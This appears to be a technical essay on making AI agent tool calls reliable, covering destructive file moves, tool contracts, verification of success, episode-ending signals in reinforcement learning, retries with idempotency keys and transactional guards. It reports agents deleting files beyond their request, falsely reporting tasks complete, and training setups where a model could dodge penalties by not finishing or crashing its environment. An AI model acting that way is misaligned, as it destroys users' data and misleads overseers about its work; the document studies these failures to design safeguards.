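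A precondition that the destination is an existing folder gives the same result without relying on mkdir to report failure correctly. Shells can already enforce it. When one commenter ended the destination with a backslash, which marks it as a folder, Windows reported that it could not find the path and moved nothing. Linux has an option that always treats the destination as a folder. JP Software's replacement for the Windows shell has an option that checks for the folder and asks whether to create it.

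A move command that cannot overwrite files would have allowed the first step and blocked the other two. That leaves a.txt on the desktop with a strange name, but nobody loses any data. Such a command also covers a case that the folder check misses, where the folder exists and already contains a different a.txt.

A dedicated tool can combine these clauses:

```
TOOL  move_into_folder

INPUTS
  files:   names of files in the working folder
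  folder:  path of the destination

PRECONDITIONS
  The destination exists and is a folder.
  It contains nothing with the name of a listed file.

POSTCONDITION
  Every listed file is in the destination, under its
  old name and with its old contents.

FAILURE SIGNALS
  refused:  nothing moved; gives the false precondition
  partial:  lists the files that moved and those that did not
  unknown:  the runtime could not read one of the folders
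```

The refund tool did not need "partial", because a refund is one payment. Moving many files can stop halfway, for instance when another program has one of them open, and the model then needs a list of which files to look for and where.

Nobody can write such a contract for every shell command. A shell runs any program on the machine, including ones the agent wrote a minute earlier, and the same deletion can come from a delete command, a script or a version-control tool. But a developer can write contracts for the few operations that destroy data most often, provide those operations as separate tools, and leave the shell for reading files and running tests.

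The agent can still delete files through the shell unless something stops it. Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* describes policy rules that match patterns in the text of a command, which helps with familiar cases, but there are many others. One commenter on Gupta's post had asked Claude to remove a single function, and it deleted the whole source file with the standard delete command. Another saw Claude discard a commit, a saved version of the project, with a git command, which a rule against the delete command would miss.

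The more general remedy is to guarantee that the runtime can restore the folder after any shell command. The runtime takes a snapshot before each command, so it does not need to interpret the command. A commenter pointed out that a sandbox alone would not have helped Gupta, since the files were inside the project folder, where the agent was allowed to work. The snapshots have to be kept out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can delete a project can also delete the version history inside it. Snapshots cannot undo effects outside the machine, such as a sent email, so those still need the specific contract.

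### Who certifies success

In Gupta's case, the same model issued the commands, judged whether they had worked and later explained why they hadn't. Robot designers can't rely on exit codes, because a gripper that closes without grasping anything doesn't return one. Two robot-agent designs from the summer of 2026 use something other than the model that plans the actions to judge whether they worked.

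*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into an agent that proposes each step, an interface that checks and dispatches it, and a world that carries it out. Every tool declares a class of side effect, such as read-only or world-changing. The interface runs world-changing calls one at a time. After each one, even when the call's outcome is unknown, it requires a fresh observation before any action that depends on the new state. If repeated observations fail, the system stops.

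The host, which is the runtime outside the model's control, accepts a report of reward or completion only with a receipt that the host has attested, so the agent can't complete the task just by declaring it done. The receipt's execution and session numbers must also match the current turn, which prevents the agent from reusing a receipt from an earlier success. Ordinary tool code can't issue a valid receipt.

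In Gupta's case, mkdir would count as world-changing, so the runtime would list the desktop before it allowed a move. The listing would show no new folder. If the move tool also declared the folder's existence as a precondition, the interface would block the call however the model interpreted the listing.

Chen and colleagues tested a version with only three robot tools (observe, mark a point, move to it) on 130 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated object handling. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The system solved 117 tasks (90.0%) with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, 83 (63.8%) with Terra and 62 (47.7%) with Luna. With Sol, it solved 92 on the first attempt.

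Every run used the same design and only the planner changed, so these figures show how much still depends on the model when the rules for success are fixed. They don't measure what the receipts contribute. The simulator makes certification easy because it knows where every object is. On a real robot, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the verdict often has to come from sensors, a checking model or a person. The extra observations also require more calls to the planner and slow the work.

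*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that splits the tool contract in two. The model reads the tool's name and description, while only a separate evaluator reads the postcondition. The runtime starts the evaluator after every attempt to handle an object, so the model can't skip the check. The evaluator decides when the action should end and whether it succeeded, and it diagnoses the cause of a failure.

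Hiding the postcondition prevents a model from wording its report to fit the test. Hiding it conflicts slightly with Meyer's rule against hidden clauses, although a hidden test of the result demands nothing extra of the caller before the call. The model could also plan for one idea of success while the evaluator checks another, so the visible description has to be accurate.

Wang and colleagues also work out how good the evaluator must be. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, α the chance that the evaluator judges an attempt correctly, and k the number of attempts allowed. The system tries again whenever the evaluator reports failure, rightly or wrongly, which happens with probability

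r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

The step ends well on a given attempt if the attempt succeeds and the evaluator agrees, which has probability pα. Adding up the k possible attempts gives the chance that the step ends in a real success:

p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

With the paper's example values, p = 0.85 and k = 5, a ten-step task succeeds 20% of the time without any checking. A perfect evaluator raises that to 99.9%, and one that is right 90% of the time raises it to 82%. An evaluator that guesses at random lowers it to 14%, because it sends some good results back for another try and lets some bad ones through.

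This calculation assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Wang and colleagues consider that cautious, since a good system learns from the diagnosis. For file operations, the assumption can be far too optimistic, because once b.txt has overwritten a.txt, a retry can't move a.txt.

They also write that people take an α of about 1 for granted in software because of exit codes. The rename that returned 0 is a counterexample, because an exit code reports whether a program's command succeeded, not whether the user's task did. But files are much easier to check than a robot's grip. A few lines of code can list a folder and compare names and contents with a record made before the move. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta attributed the failure to the agent never making such a check after mkdir. That was the right time for it, since a check after the moves could only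 have counted the missing files.

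## One signal with two meanings: the end of an episode in OpenAI Gym

Gupta's agent went wrong while doing a job, but a poorly declared signal can also do damage while a model is still learning, as it did in OpenAI Gym, a 2016 reinforcement learning toolkit. In reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly picks an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the learner to collect more total reward.

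Gym offered one interface to many environments, including simulated robots. At its centre was a function called step, which resembles a tool call with four declared outputs:

```
observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

The last output, info, was a dictionary for anything extra. The done flag told the caller that the episode, meaning one run at the task, was over. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced the toolkit, describes an episode as lasting until the environment reaches a terminal state, such as a walking robot having fallen. But Gym also set done to true when it cut an episode off at a time limit.

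### Why the two endings need different arithmetic

Many learners estimate a value V(s) for each state s. It is the total reward they can expect from there on, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The bracket is the total from the next state, s′, so V(s) should on average equal r + γV(s′). After each step, without waiting for the episode to end, the learner calculates r + γV(s′) from its current estimate of V(s′) and moves V(s) towards that target. This is called bootstrapping.

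After a true end there are no more rewards, so V(s′) is 0 and the target is just r. After a time limit the robot is still on its feet, and s′ is worth as much as it would have been without the limit, so the target remains r + γV(s′). With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 50, the targets are:

- 1 if the robot fell
- 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 if the time ran out

Code that reads only the done flag uses 1 as the target in both cases. Suppose the limit ends the episode on one in ten visits to a state from which the robot would have kept walking. With V(s′) held at 50, the estimate for that state settles near 0.9 × 50.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 45.55 instead of 50.5. Part of this error carries over to earlier states, because their targets depend on this estimate. A robot that falls early never reaches the limit, so the code mistakes the limit for a fall more often as the robot gets better at walking.

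### Experiments with time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, as in a race to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the episode truly ends when time runs out. The learner then needs to see how much time remains, since the same position is worth less with two steps left than with 200. If the limit exists only to make practice more varied, the learner should bootstrap when time runs out.

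One of the paper's examples is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and the episode stops after three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when three steps could not get it there, which is the wrong policy both with and without the time limit. A learner that was given the remaining time went for the nearest goal if it was within reach and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy under the limit. A learner that bootstrapped at the limit always went for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a limit.

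The larger tests used PPO, a common training algorithm, on simulated robots. On Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker2d, Pardo and colleagues trained with episodes of 300 steps and tested with episodes of up to a million. PPO with bootstrapping at the time limit clearly beat standard PPO. Even when trained on 200-step episodes, the bootstrapping version could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping version reached far more targets than standard PPO.

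The fault can also look like a problem with the buffer in which many learners store past experience for reuse. Earlier work had found that a large buffer can badly hurt learning, and Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid task over 30 random seeds. When the learner bootstrapped at the time limit, buffer size made almost no difference. A researcher who saw only the first result would probably have spent time tuning the buffer.

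Standard learners often still did reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that some limits are so long that a learner hardly ever reaches them.

### The repair in Gym 0.26

Gym did offer a way to tell the endings apart. Its info dictionary could contain an entry, "TimeLimit.truncated", which showed whether the limit had ended the episode. Few people knew about it, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* attributes this to missing documentation. Farama maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. In July 2022, the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is another common algorithm), and only one handled the endings correctly. Farama's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most implementations of deep reinforcement learning incorrect because they mishandle the endings.

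Version 0.25 introduced a new step function but left it off by default. Version 0.26 made it the standard in September 2022, as Gym's *Release notes for v0.26.0* record, and Gymnasium has kept it:

```
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

*Gymnasium* (2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the environment has reached, and truncation as a more or less arbitrary cutoff. Both can apply at once. If the robot falls on its last permitted step, for example, the target is r, because the robot did fall.

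The maintainers considered a proposal that would not have broken old code. It kept four outputs and replaced `done` with a value that worked as an ordinary true or false but also carried the reason the episode ended. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running and ignoring the reason, so nobody would have had cause to fix them. With five outputs, a line that expects four stops with an error.

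The change therefore broke every training loop written in the old style, including the correct ones. CERN's *Migration Guide for COI v0.9*, written for users of one of the laboratory's own software packages, warns of both the fifth output and the removal of the old dictionary entry. The removal is easier to miss. A developer who fixed the line that raised the error but kept looking for "TimeLimit.truncated", with "false" as the fallback, would have reintroduced the fault.

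A second route back is a line that appears in the official examples:

```
done = terminated or truncated
```

This test works for deciding when to reset the environment, but not for choosing the learning target. Other software can also lose the distinction between termination and truncation further along. In *How RLlib distinguish terminated/truncated situation in Server-client configuration?*, a user of the training library RLlib points out that the library's example client receives both values but seems to pass neither to the server.

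Even when both flags are correct, a learner can bootstrap from the value of the wrong state. Many environments reset themselves as soon as an episode ends, so the observation they return is the first of the next episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library that keeps the two flags, therefore saves the finished episode's last observation in `info`.

### How environments for language models report endings

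Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning in environments where the model runs commands, edits files or browses websites. For *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) built the same environment in six frameworks and found no standard protocol. GEM keeps Gymnasium's five outputs, but other frameworks signal the end of an episode with a single flag or a named stopping rule.

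OpenEnv marks the end of an episode with a single flag. The project has broad backing, and its coordinating committee includes Nvidia, Meta-PyTorch and Prime Intellect, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Core API*, a step returns an observation, a reward, done and an optional dictionary of metadata. An environment's author can put the reason for the ending in the metadata, and a trainer can use it if its developer knows to look there. Gym's workaround operated the same way. Hugging Face's introductory page, *Concepts*, also lists done as the signal, but its example loop tests a field called terminated.

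A caller can set a timeout for each OpenEnv step, but the step's response has no field to show that the timeout expired. Such a field still wouldn't show whether the action had already taken effect. OpenEnv does report some infrastructure errors separately, through a server message type for errors and library exceptions for cases such as a full server or a missing session.

Verifiers, a framework from Prime Intellect, records much more about how an episode ends. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, a finished episode has separate fields for completion, truncation, the stopping rule that applied and any error. Timeouts, turn limits and overlong prompts each have their own built-in stopping rule. Prime Intellect's *Environments*, a guide to a version the company is retiring, also distinguishes tool errors from infrastructure errors. The environment's author chooses which tool errors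 end the episode, and the model receives the others as messages so it can try to recover.

NVIDIA added the distinction to its framework, NeMo Gym, in stages. The *Release Notes* for version 0.5 describe a fix for "silent rollout zeroing", a fault that appeared with 300 to 1,500 episodes running at once. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task. Version 0.6 can set failed calls aside and report which attempts are missing. Version 0.7 distinguishes infrastructure failures from unsuccessful attempts. It can also count missing attempts as zero, because leaving them out may inflate a model's evaluation score.

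### What a false zero does to training

Many methods for training language models don't estimate V(s), so Gym's error can't occur in its original form. They run several attempts at the same task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the rest. If the environment reports a crash as a zero, the crash is counted as a failed attempt in this comparison.

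*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents to operate simulated apps, removes such attempts before it computes the average. The order matters. Take four attempts of which two succeeded, one failed, and one ended when the server crashed. These are the differences from the average, leaving out a later step that rescales them:

| Attempt | Crash counted as 0 | Average first, then crash removed | Crash removed first |
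|---|---|---|---|
| Success (each) | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Failure | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Server crash | −0.50 | no effect | no effect |

Counting the crash as a zero discourages whatever the model was doing when the server went down. Removing the crash after calculating the average prevents that, but the false zero still lowers the average used for the other three.

Attempts that reach a time or length limit are harder to classify, and the evidence on them is mixed. *SWE-Master* (2026) trains coding agents and at first gave cut-off attempts a reward of zero, even when they had made progress. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. To fix this, *SWE-Master* forced a submission from such attempts and adjusted the reward according to why the attempt stopped. It also excludes attempts whose container (the isolated machine the agent works in) failed to start.

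*DAPO* (2025) found that penalising overlong answers disrupted training on mathematics, because a sound argument could lose reward just for being long. Leaving those answers out of the update made training more stable. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from leaving them out, and the answers grew longer than under any other method in the comparison. The length limit may explain some of the disagreement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving out cut-off answers helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000, and did worse than penalising them at 32,000.

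That pattern fits the two situations that Pardo and colleagues described. A short limit interrupts many answers that were on course, so a penalty is mostly noise. An answer still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is more likely to have gone wrong. A deployed model also has a length limit, so a limit that long is closer to being part of the task.

Leaving out every cut-off attempt also lets the model avoid failure by not finishing. A model that finishes only 10% of its answers and gets 90% of those right solves 9% of the tasks, but judged on finished answers alone, it looks better than one that finishes every answer and gets 60% right. *EasyPPO* (2026) observed this problem in training with a value estimate. Rewards collapsed repeatedly when cut-off answers were left in. When they were removed from both the model's updates and the value estimate's, the reward on finished answers rose, but the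 share of cut-off answers approached 100%. The solution was to remove them only from the model's updates and keep them for the value estimate, so that running out of length still counted against the model.

Crashes need the same care, because an agent that runs its own code can cause them. *Explore More, Drift Less* removes a crashed attempt only when something outside the attempt caused the crash. If the agent's program used up its memory allowance, the attempt counts as a failure. If such attempts were removed, the model could avoid a bad score by crashing its environment.

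An infrastructure fault can also do harm without ending the attempt. *Belayer* (2026), which presents a recovery system for this kind of training, describes a model that mistook such a fault for a memory problem in its task. The model changed its next action and never exposed the real bug. Yet *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes developers who deliberately add temporary command failures and truncated outputs so that the model learns to keep diagnosing when something breaks. A temporary failure is useful practice if the model can recognise it and recover, so the tool's result has to show that the command failed to run rather than look like a finding about the code.

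## When the reply is lost: two experiments on retries and recovery

In Gym, a single flag covered two endings that needed different calculations. A timeout can also cover two outcomes that need different responses. Suppose a shop's agent tries to send a customer 50 euros through a payment tool that has none of the refund contract's checks, and the call times out. Either the request never reached the payment service, or the service paid and its reply was lost. A retry may therefore pay the customer twice, and giving up may leave them with nothing.

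### Two histories with no safe action in common

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the general condition. Let h be the history in which the service paid, and h′ the history in which the request never arrived. Γ(h) is everything the agent can observe through the interface after h, and A(h) is the set of next actions that are safe after h under the task's rules. No policy can guarantee a safe choice if

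Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The two histories look identical to the agent, so it acts the same way after both. No action is safe after both, so in one of them the agent is wrong. A more capable model has the same problem, because the missing fact isn't in anything it can read. It may have learned that lost replies are more common than lost requests and guess accordingly, but the guess can still be wrong.

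Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the agent repeats the call with probability q, it pays twice with probability q in h and leaves the customer unpaid with probability 1 − q in h′. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

The argument depends on what counts as safe. If the shop accepts "stop and ask a colleague" as a proper way to end the task, that action is safe after both histories and the condition no longer holds. Wang's framework allows this, since a task's rules can count a refusal or an abort as correct. The argument applies when the agent must finish the job without help.

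Each half of the condition has a possible remedy. One is to make the histories look different, so that Γ(h) ≠ Γ(h′). An up-to-date payment ledger that the agent can read does this. The other is to make one action safe after either history. An idempotency key, which is a label the caller attaches to a request, does this. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can resend the refund without learning which history it is in. The refund contract used both remedies. Its verifier reads the ledger, and the support case number serves as the key.

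### Verify before retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put both remedies into a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools. They call a tool call atomic if its reply faithfully reports what happened to the world, and they list four ways in which real calls fall short:

- Timeout after dispatch: the server has started or finished the action, but no reply arrives in time.
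- Delayed visibility: the action worked, but a read soon afterwards still shows the old state.
- Partial success: only some of the effects happened, and the reply may nevertheless report success.
- Stale conflict: the action fails because another process has changed the data since the agent last read it.

Each action has a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. The third value is there for delayed visibility, where a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. The wrapper then works as follows:

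1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits briefly and runs the verifier.
4. On "true", it reports success and sends nothing more.
5. On "false", it sends the request again with the same key.
6. On "unknown", it goes round again, and it reports failure when it runs out of rounds.

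Step 6 discards the third value, which the refund contract kept as a separate outcome, and a model that receives "failure" may reasonably repeat the call. With one retry allowed, as in the experiment, the printed algorithm also ends its loop right after the second request and returns "failure" without reading the reply. The experiment's code may handle this better.

The key has a weakness too. Mansoor and colleagues compute it as

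k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

A hash function turns its input into a short string, and the same input always gives the same string. The time bucket is the clock time rounded down to some interval. Without it, if a customer were owed the same refund again next month, the new request would produce the old key and the customer would get no money.

Within one run of the wrapper, the clock doesn't matter because every attempt reuses the stored key. The danger comes when something recomputes the key, for instance because the model has read "failure" and called again, or because the runtime restarted and lost the old key. Suppose the buckets last ten minutes. An attempt at 10:09 belongs to the 10:00 bucket and an attempt at 10:11 to the 10:10 bucket, so the keys differ and the service pays twice. If a bucket lasts B minutes and the attempts are d minutes apart, with d less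 than B, the chance of crossing a boundary is d/B, here 20%. Longer buckets lower that chance but block more intentional repeat payments. Including the agent's identity in the formula causes the same problem when another agent takes over the job. It is safer to derive the key from the operation itself, such as the support case, and to store it before the first attempt.

### What the wrapper achieved

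Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent had to create a customer record, mark it active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other it had to record an invoice. At the high fault level, the chance of a fault was 35% for timeouts, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for conflicts. Each cell of the table covers 25 runs.

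| Task, fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
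| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Duplicates fell in all six settings. Mansoor and colleagues call every reduction significant, but two of the six p-values are above the usual 5% threshold. This is probably because the sample was small, with only 25 runs per cell, rather than because there was no effect.

The choice of baseline matters more. The baseline prompt told the agent to retry a failed call without checking anything first and to leave out idempotency keys. The table therefore compares the wrapper with a policy nobody would recommend, and can't show how the wrapper compares with a model that is free to check for itself.

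All 25 wrapped runs of the customer task succeeded at the high fault level, even though five of them contained a duplicate. This is probably because a verifier checks only what its postcondition covers, and the printed postcondition for that task covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages.

In a separate test at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues removed parts of the wrapper. The blind baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in about 72%, and a version that verified but never retried in about 80%. The duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20% respectively. Retrying added nothing in this test and may have done some harm.

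I would be careful about generalising from that, because in each version the two figures add up to 100%, as though a run failed exactly when it contained a duplicate. If no run failed for lack of a retry, retrying could only hurt. The verify-only wrapper never repeats a call on its own, so the duplicates in 20% of its runs presumably came from the model calling again after it read "failure".

### Requests that are still on their way

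*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it lets the models check for themselves whether a write worked. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. Li told the models to make every action happen exactly once, and graded each episode against a ledger of what happened. When a write had worked and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked whether it had worked before retrying. Li also gave four of the models the verification half of Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, without the keys, and the share of episodes with every effect present exactly once stayed at about 72%.

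The same strong models did badly when the request was merely slow. When a timed-out request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. They checked, found no sign of the action, and sent the request again, and then the original took effect as well.

Li proves that no amount of checking fixes this for a tool without keys. Suppose a policy always finishes the task within time T when the original request never takes effect. It must then send a new request by time T. If the original request instead takes effect after a delay δ, and reads lag behind writes by λ, then whenever δ is longer than T + λ, the agent sees exactly the same things up to time T. It therefore sends the new request here too and causes a duplicate. This is Wang's condition again, with a ledger that the agent can read but that doesn't show requests that have yet to take effect.

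Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out the possibilities after a timeout and a read that finds nothing. Applied to the refund, the number of payments in the end is:

| Next action | Request is dead | Request is still running | Paid, but the ledger lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

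Under their rule, a retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence rules out both an existing payment and a later one. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it turns out well.

Waiting is an alternative to keys if somebody knows how long a request can stay in transit. With Li's fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking raised exactly-once success to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave 84%, and an episode took 50 simulated minutes on average. Offering a key on every write and letting the models decide whether and how to use it gave 92% in under a minute.

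The models attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and duplicates from slow requests fell from 61% to 9%. When the network delivered one request twice, keys cut duplicates from 74% to 7%. A check can't help in that case, because the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to look.

The remaining duplicates from slow requests came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 repeats that carried the original key caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both times the action happened twice. Recomputing a time bucket for the retry has the same effect as adding that suffix.

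A model can also retry with the wrong key from its context. Liu and colleagues gave models the original key and the full rules, and in some prompts added a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three related OpenAI models, reused the original key in all 40 trials when there was no second key. When the prompt labeled the second key "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 trials, retried with the wrong key in 11 and gave up in 19. With the label "Alternative key string", it reused the original 39 times. The larger models, Sol and Terra, reused the original every time. The runtime can avoid the problem by attaching the key itself, as it fills in the order number for a refund.

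Two of Li's other results bear on how to write the contract. Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check a write (13%) than when they could check it (28% to 31%), because they asked a human operator instead of trusting a read that missed the slow request. Adding a safety layer advertised as verifying before any retry made GPT-6 Sol escalate less often, and its duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%. If a verifier can't detect requests in transit, its description should state that.

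### AFT-Bench: changing only the interface

Li varied models, faults and contracts together on a large scale. Wang's own experiment, AFT-Bench (for Agent-First Tooling), isolates one feature of the interface at a time. Each comparison is a pair of runs with the same task, starting state, fault, model and controlling program, and only the interface differs. Wang first ran the benchmark with a scripted controller, froze the tasks and measures, and then used three models: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six workloads per model gave 2,385 rows of results. Seven comparisons were fixed in advance:

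| Feature added | Situation | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Showing tools on demand | 10 to 1,000 tools available | 4,013 fewer tokens of tool descriptions |
| Showing tools on demand | 10 to 1,000 tools available | Right tool found 1.4 points more often |
| Resumable calls | Connection interrupted | Recovery up 100 points |
| Durable state | Runtime loses its memory | Recovery up 100 points |
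| Rules for side effects, such as idempotency | Reply lost after the action | Duplicates down 56.9 points |
| Stronger rules for side effects | Data or permissions change midway | Unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| Verification | Tool reports the wrong outcome | False final claims down 27.8 points |

All seven features passed their tests, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.0007. That is about the lowest value possible with 10,000 random permutations and a correction for seven tests, so the p-values can't be used to rank the features. The test for the second row was only whether finding the right tool had become more than 10 points worse, and the gain of 1.4 points amounts to one pair in 72.

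Resumable calls and durable state handle different failures. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute export of a year's orders. If the connection drops, the export continues, and the agent needs only an identifier to check on it. If the runtime crashes and the identifier was only in its memory, the agent needs a record stored elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol's Tasks extension offers durable handles for this.

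The design nearly guaranteed the 100-point effects, because the benchmark caused exactly the failure that the feature repairs, and the weaker interface lacked that feature. In all 72 pairs, for every model, recovery failed without the feature and succeeded with it. At most, the result adds that every model benefited from the feature when it was available. It is still a useful check that the two features do their separate jobs. Wang similarly reads the result as a property of the runtime more than of the model.

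The side-effect results depend more on the model's decisions. In the lost-reply workload, the service completes the action and then drops its response. The better interface prevented many duplicate actions, though the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. The old-style interface used for comparison lacks a group of rules, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from idempotency alone.

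The sixth row covers changes made between an agent's read and its write. Suppose an agent reads a customer record and spends a minute planning its change, and a colleague edits the record in the meantime. A guarded write carries the version number that the agent read, and the tool refuses the write if the record has a newer one. A supervisor might also withdraw the agent's authority during that minute, so the tool must check permissions again when it makes the change. Wang counts a refusal in such cases as correct, whereas a benchmark that checked only whether the record changed would mark it as a failure.

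The effect of verification varied the most between models. It reduced false final claims by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but did not reduce them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol received the evidence and could use it, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid the false claims in this workload. Gemini CLI's model, which assumed the moves of Gupta's files had succeeded, would have benefited more.

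Even strong models may still need verification. In Li's tests, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had produced a duplicate.

Wang also repeated the side-effect tests on SQLite, a database that keeps its data in a file, to check that the results didn't depend on an in-memory simulator. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none. These numbers are small, but each incident involved a real database transaction. The benchmark causes such accidents on purpose, so none of the figures estimate how often they happen in practice.

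### Holding effects back until the task is settled

Keys and verifiers handle a request after it has been sent, while two systems from 2026, Cordon and Atomix, delay the request. Both use transactions, an idea borrowed from databases. A transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect together (it commits) or leave no effects (it aborts).

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file edits and deletions go into a shadow copy that nobody else sees, while emails and other outside effects wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the runtime examines the complete chain of steps before copying the changes into the real folder and releasing the messages.

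Their reason for waiting is another version of the indistinguishability argument, published some weeks before Wang's and applied to guards rather than agents. If a harmful history and a harmless one look the same to a guard, it can't reliably decide which to let through. In their example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each call is reasonable on its own, but a guard that sees only the last message may not recognise the secret in it, so Cordon records which earlier results went into each later step. It also checks the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy at the moment of commit, in case permissions have changed during the task.

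Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort effects by whether anyone can undo them:

- A reversible effect, such as a hotel reservation, happens at once, and the runtime keeps a way to cancel it.
- A bufferable effect, such as writing a local file, waits until commit.
- An irreversible effect, such as an email, also waits, and the model gets a message that it is in the queue.

Atomix also has to decide when a transaction may commit if several agents work at once. Each transaction gets a number e that marks its place in the order. Each resource r, such as a customer's order, has a counter called its frontier, which the coordinating program advances once no earlier work on that resource can still arrive. A transaction commits only if

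frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed

Say agent A is cancelling an order in transaction 1 while agent B, in transaction 2, has read the order and plans to change its address. B can't commit until A has finished. A's cancellation raises the order's version from 7 to 8. B had read version 7, so the runtime aborts B's transaction and lets it start again from the cancelled order. Without the version check, B would wait for A to finish and then change the address on a cancelled order.

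In tests with GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, where 30% of tool calls had a fault, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly. An alternative that restores the agent's saved state and replays its steps reached 53%, which is a tie given only 30 tasks per system. The other six alternatives reached between 0 and 7%. Results were similar when Mohammadi and colleagues injected only lost replies, in 10% of calls. Atomix then completed 63% of tasks cleanly, compared with 57% for replay and 30% with no protection.

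Replay and Atomix perform differently on actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, replay sent 200 and an unprotected agent sent all 500. Atomix still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other designs also sent no invalid emails, but they needed roughly 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 lines of declarations for Atomix.

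These declarations are contract clauses, and the protection depends on their accuracy. When a developer mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent. In another test, declaring too few of the resources a tool touches led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials, while declaring too many caused no conflicts and only made agents wait for each other. A developer who is unsure should therefore declare too much, by the same reasoning as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

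In Cordon's main test, plain agents committed a harmful effect in all 45 workflows. Guards modelled on existing products stopped 14 of these, and Cordon stopped all 45. A high score was to be expected, though, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules check for. The rollback test is more independent of those rules. Across 15 trials in which an agent had made a mess of a folder, Cordon restored it well enough each time for the work to continue, typically in about 4 milliseconds. Restoring with git alone failed in all 15 because it left behind the new files that the agent had created. Cordon caused no measurable drop in success on ordinary tasks, with 90.0% on one benchmark against 87.5% without it, and 100% either way on another.

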